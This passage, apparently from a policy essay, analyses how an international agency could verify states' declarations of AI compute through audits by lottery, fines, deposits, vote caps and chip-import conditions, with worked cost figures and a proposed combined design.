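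A fee for unfounded challenges would prevent harassment but also discourage justified challenges. When the state with 30 units declares 40, the state with 15 loses 1.4 points. If each point is worth $2 million, the state with 15 loses about $1.4 million a year after accounting for its lower bill. If a wrong accusation cost $1 million and a correct one restored a year's loss, that state would complain only if it were more than about 42 per cent sure it was right. It might also wait for another member to take the risk.

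Suspending a liar's votes is easier than collecting a fine. A year without votes would cost the state with 30 units $60 million at $2 million a point, if it still had to pay its dues. With audits one year in five, the expected loss is $12 million. That is more than the $6.4 million the state would gain by declaring 40 units, but less than the $16.2 million it would gain by declaring 60. Because the punishment is the same for any lie, it deters small lies but gives a state that has decided to lie an incentive to tell a bigger one. Suspension also has no effect on a state that declares nothing, since that state has already given up its votes.

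### Uncollectable fines, secrets and refusals to join

The fines in these calculations are large compared with dues. A state fined $2.5 million a unit for hiding all 30 of its units would owe $75 million, two and a half times its yearly dues under an accurate declaration. Powerful governments already pay the UN late or not at all, and an international agency couldn't seize their property.

Members could pay deposits when they join, so that the agency would already hold the money, but the fine could then be no larger than the deposit. The state with 30 units gains $15 million by hiding everything. If the most it could lose were a deposit of $30 million, a year's dues, the agency would have to audit it every other year instead of every fifth. Another possible penalty is to cut off chip imports, which would hurt most countries more than a fine but would hardly worry the United States.

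A limit on penalties also changes which rule is best. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a prize whose organiser can punish a winner who lied, but only up to a limit. With few candidates, the best rule awards the prize to the highest claim but sets a minimum and a maximum for claims. With many candidates, the organiser shortlists everyone whose claim is above a threshold and some of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

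An agency could similarly stop counting compute for votes at 40 units, so that declaring 1,000 would bring no more votes than declaring 40. The largest member's share of the votes would then drop from 50 to 44.4 per cent, even though it had declared honestly. It would be hard to persuade that state to accept the cut because the agency couldn't punish other members' lies.

Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained inspections could also compromise sensitive information and concentrate power. They suggest limiting checks to large-scale compute, thoroughly vetting any monitoring devices, and requiring several parties to approve enforcement. Counting chips reveals less than monitoring what they compute, though a government such as the UAE's might fear disclosing even the chips' locations.

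The loss of secrets during inspections affects a state's honesty only if lying reduces that loss. Suppose each inspection exposes secrets worth $20 million to the state. If the agency inspects the state one year in five whatever it declares, the state loses an average of $4 million a year whether or not it lies. But if declaring 20 units when it has 30 halves the chance of inspection, the lie saves $2 million a year. The agency should therefore choose audits by lottery rather than send more inspectors to the states that declare the most.

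A state can also choose not to be a member. If the state with 30 units values a point at $0.5 million, honest membership costs it $15 million a year more than its votes are worth. Without fines, it could avoid that loss by declaring nothing. Once fines make this too risky, it does better by leaving. Rules that make honesty the best choice for members may therefore cause a state that would have lied to leave and report nothing. To keep such a state, the agency would have to offer it at least $15 million a year in other benefits, such as access to chips or computing time.

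Member states might refuse particular inspections. According to Baker and colleagues, an agreement can define refusal as a violation and treat it as a sign of a more serious one, as nuclear inspectors do. The state then can't gain by keeping inspectors out and claiming that nobody has proved anything. North Korea, however, responded to such pressure by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

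### A combined design

An agency could combine these rules so that each makes up for a weakness in another. Every member would get a few basic votes, and more only for chips on its territory that inspectors had counted. It would pay fees on those chips and on any others that, according to sellers' records, were in the country and that the government couldn't account for. A member that sent no figures would pay fees based on the high end of outside estimates and get only its basic votes.

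Each year the agency would choose a fifth of its members by lottery for a full audit, and any member could request an additional audit by risking a deposit. A panel independent of the member governments would rule on disputed findings. Only states that accepted audits could import advanced chips, which would give governments with little interest in votes a reason to join.

Since false claims would bring no votes, fines would only have to deter states from hiding compute. Leaving aside the basic votes, an expected fine of $1 million per hidden unit would deter even a state that places no value on votes. If auditors with access to sales records found 80 per cent of hidden units, the fine would have to be $6.25 million for each unit found. A state that hid 10 of its 30 units would save at most about $8 million a year and face an expected fine of $10 million.

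The design is weakest against compute that appears in nobody's records. A state that makes or smuggles chips could install them at an undisclosed site. If auditors found only 5 per cent of such units, the fine would have to rise to $100 million per unit, or $1 billion for 10. No deposit would be that large, and an import ban would not deter a country that makes its own chips. The design would get accurate declarations from states that want votes and buy chips on the open market, but it could do little about a large state willing to give up votes to keep its compute secret.
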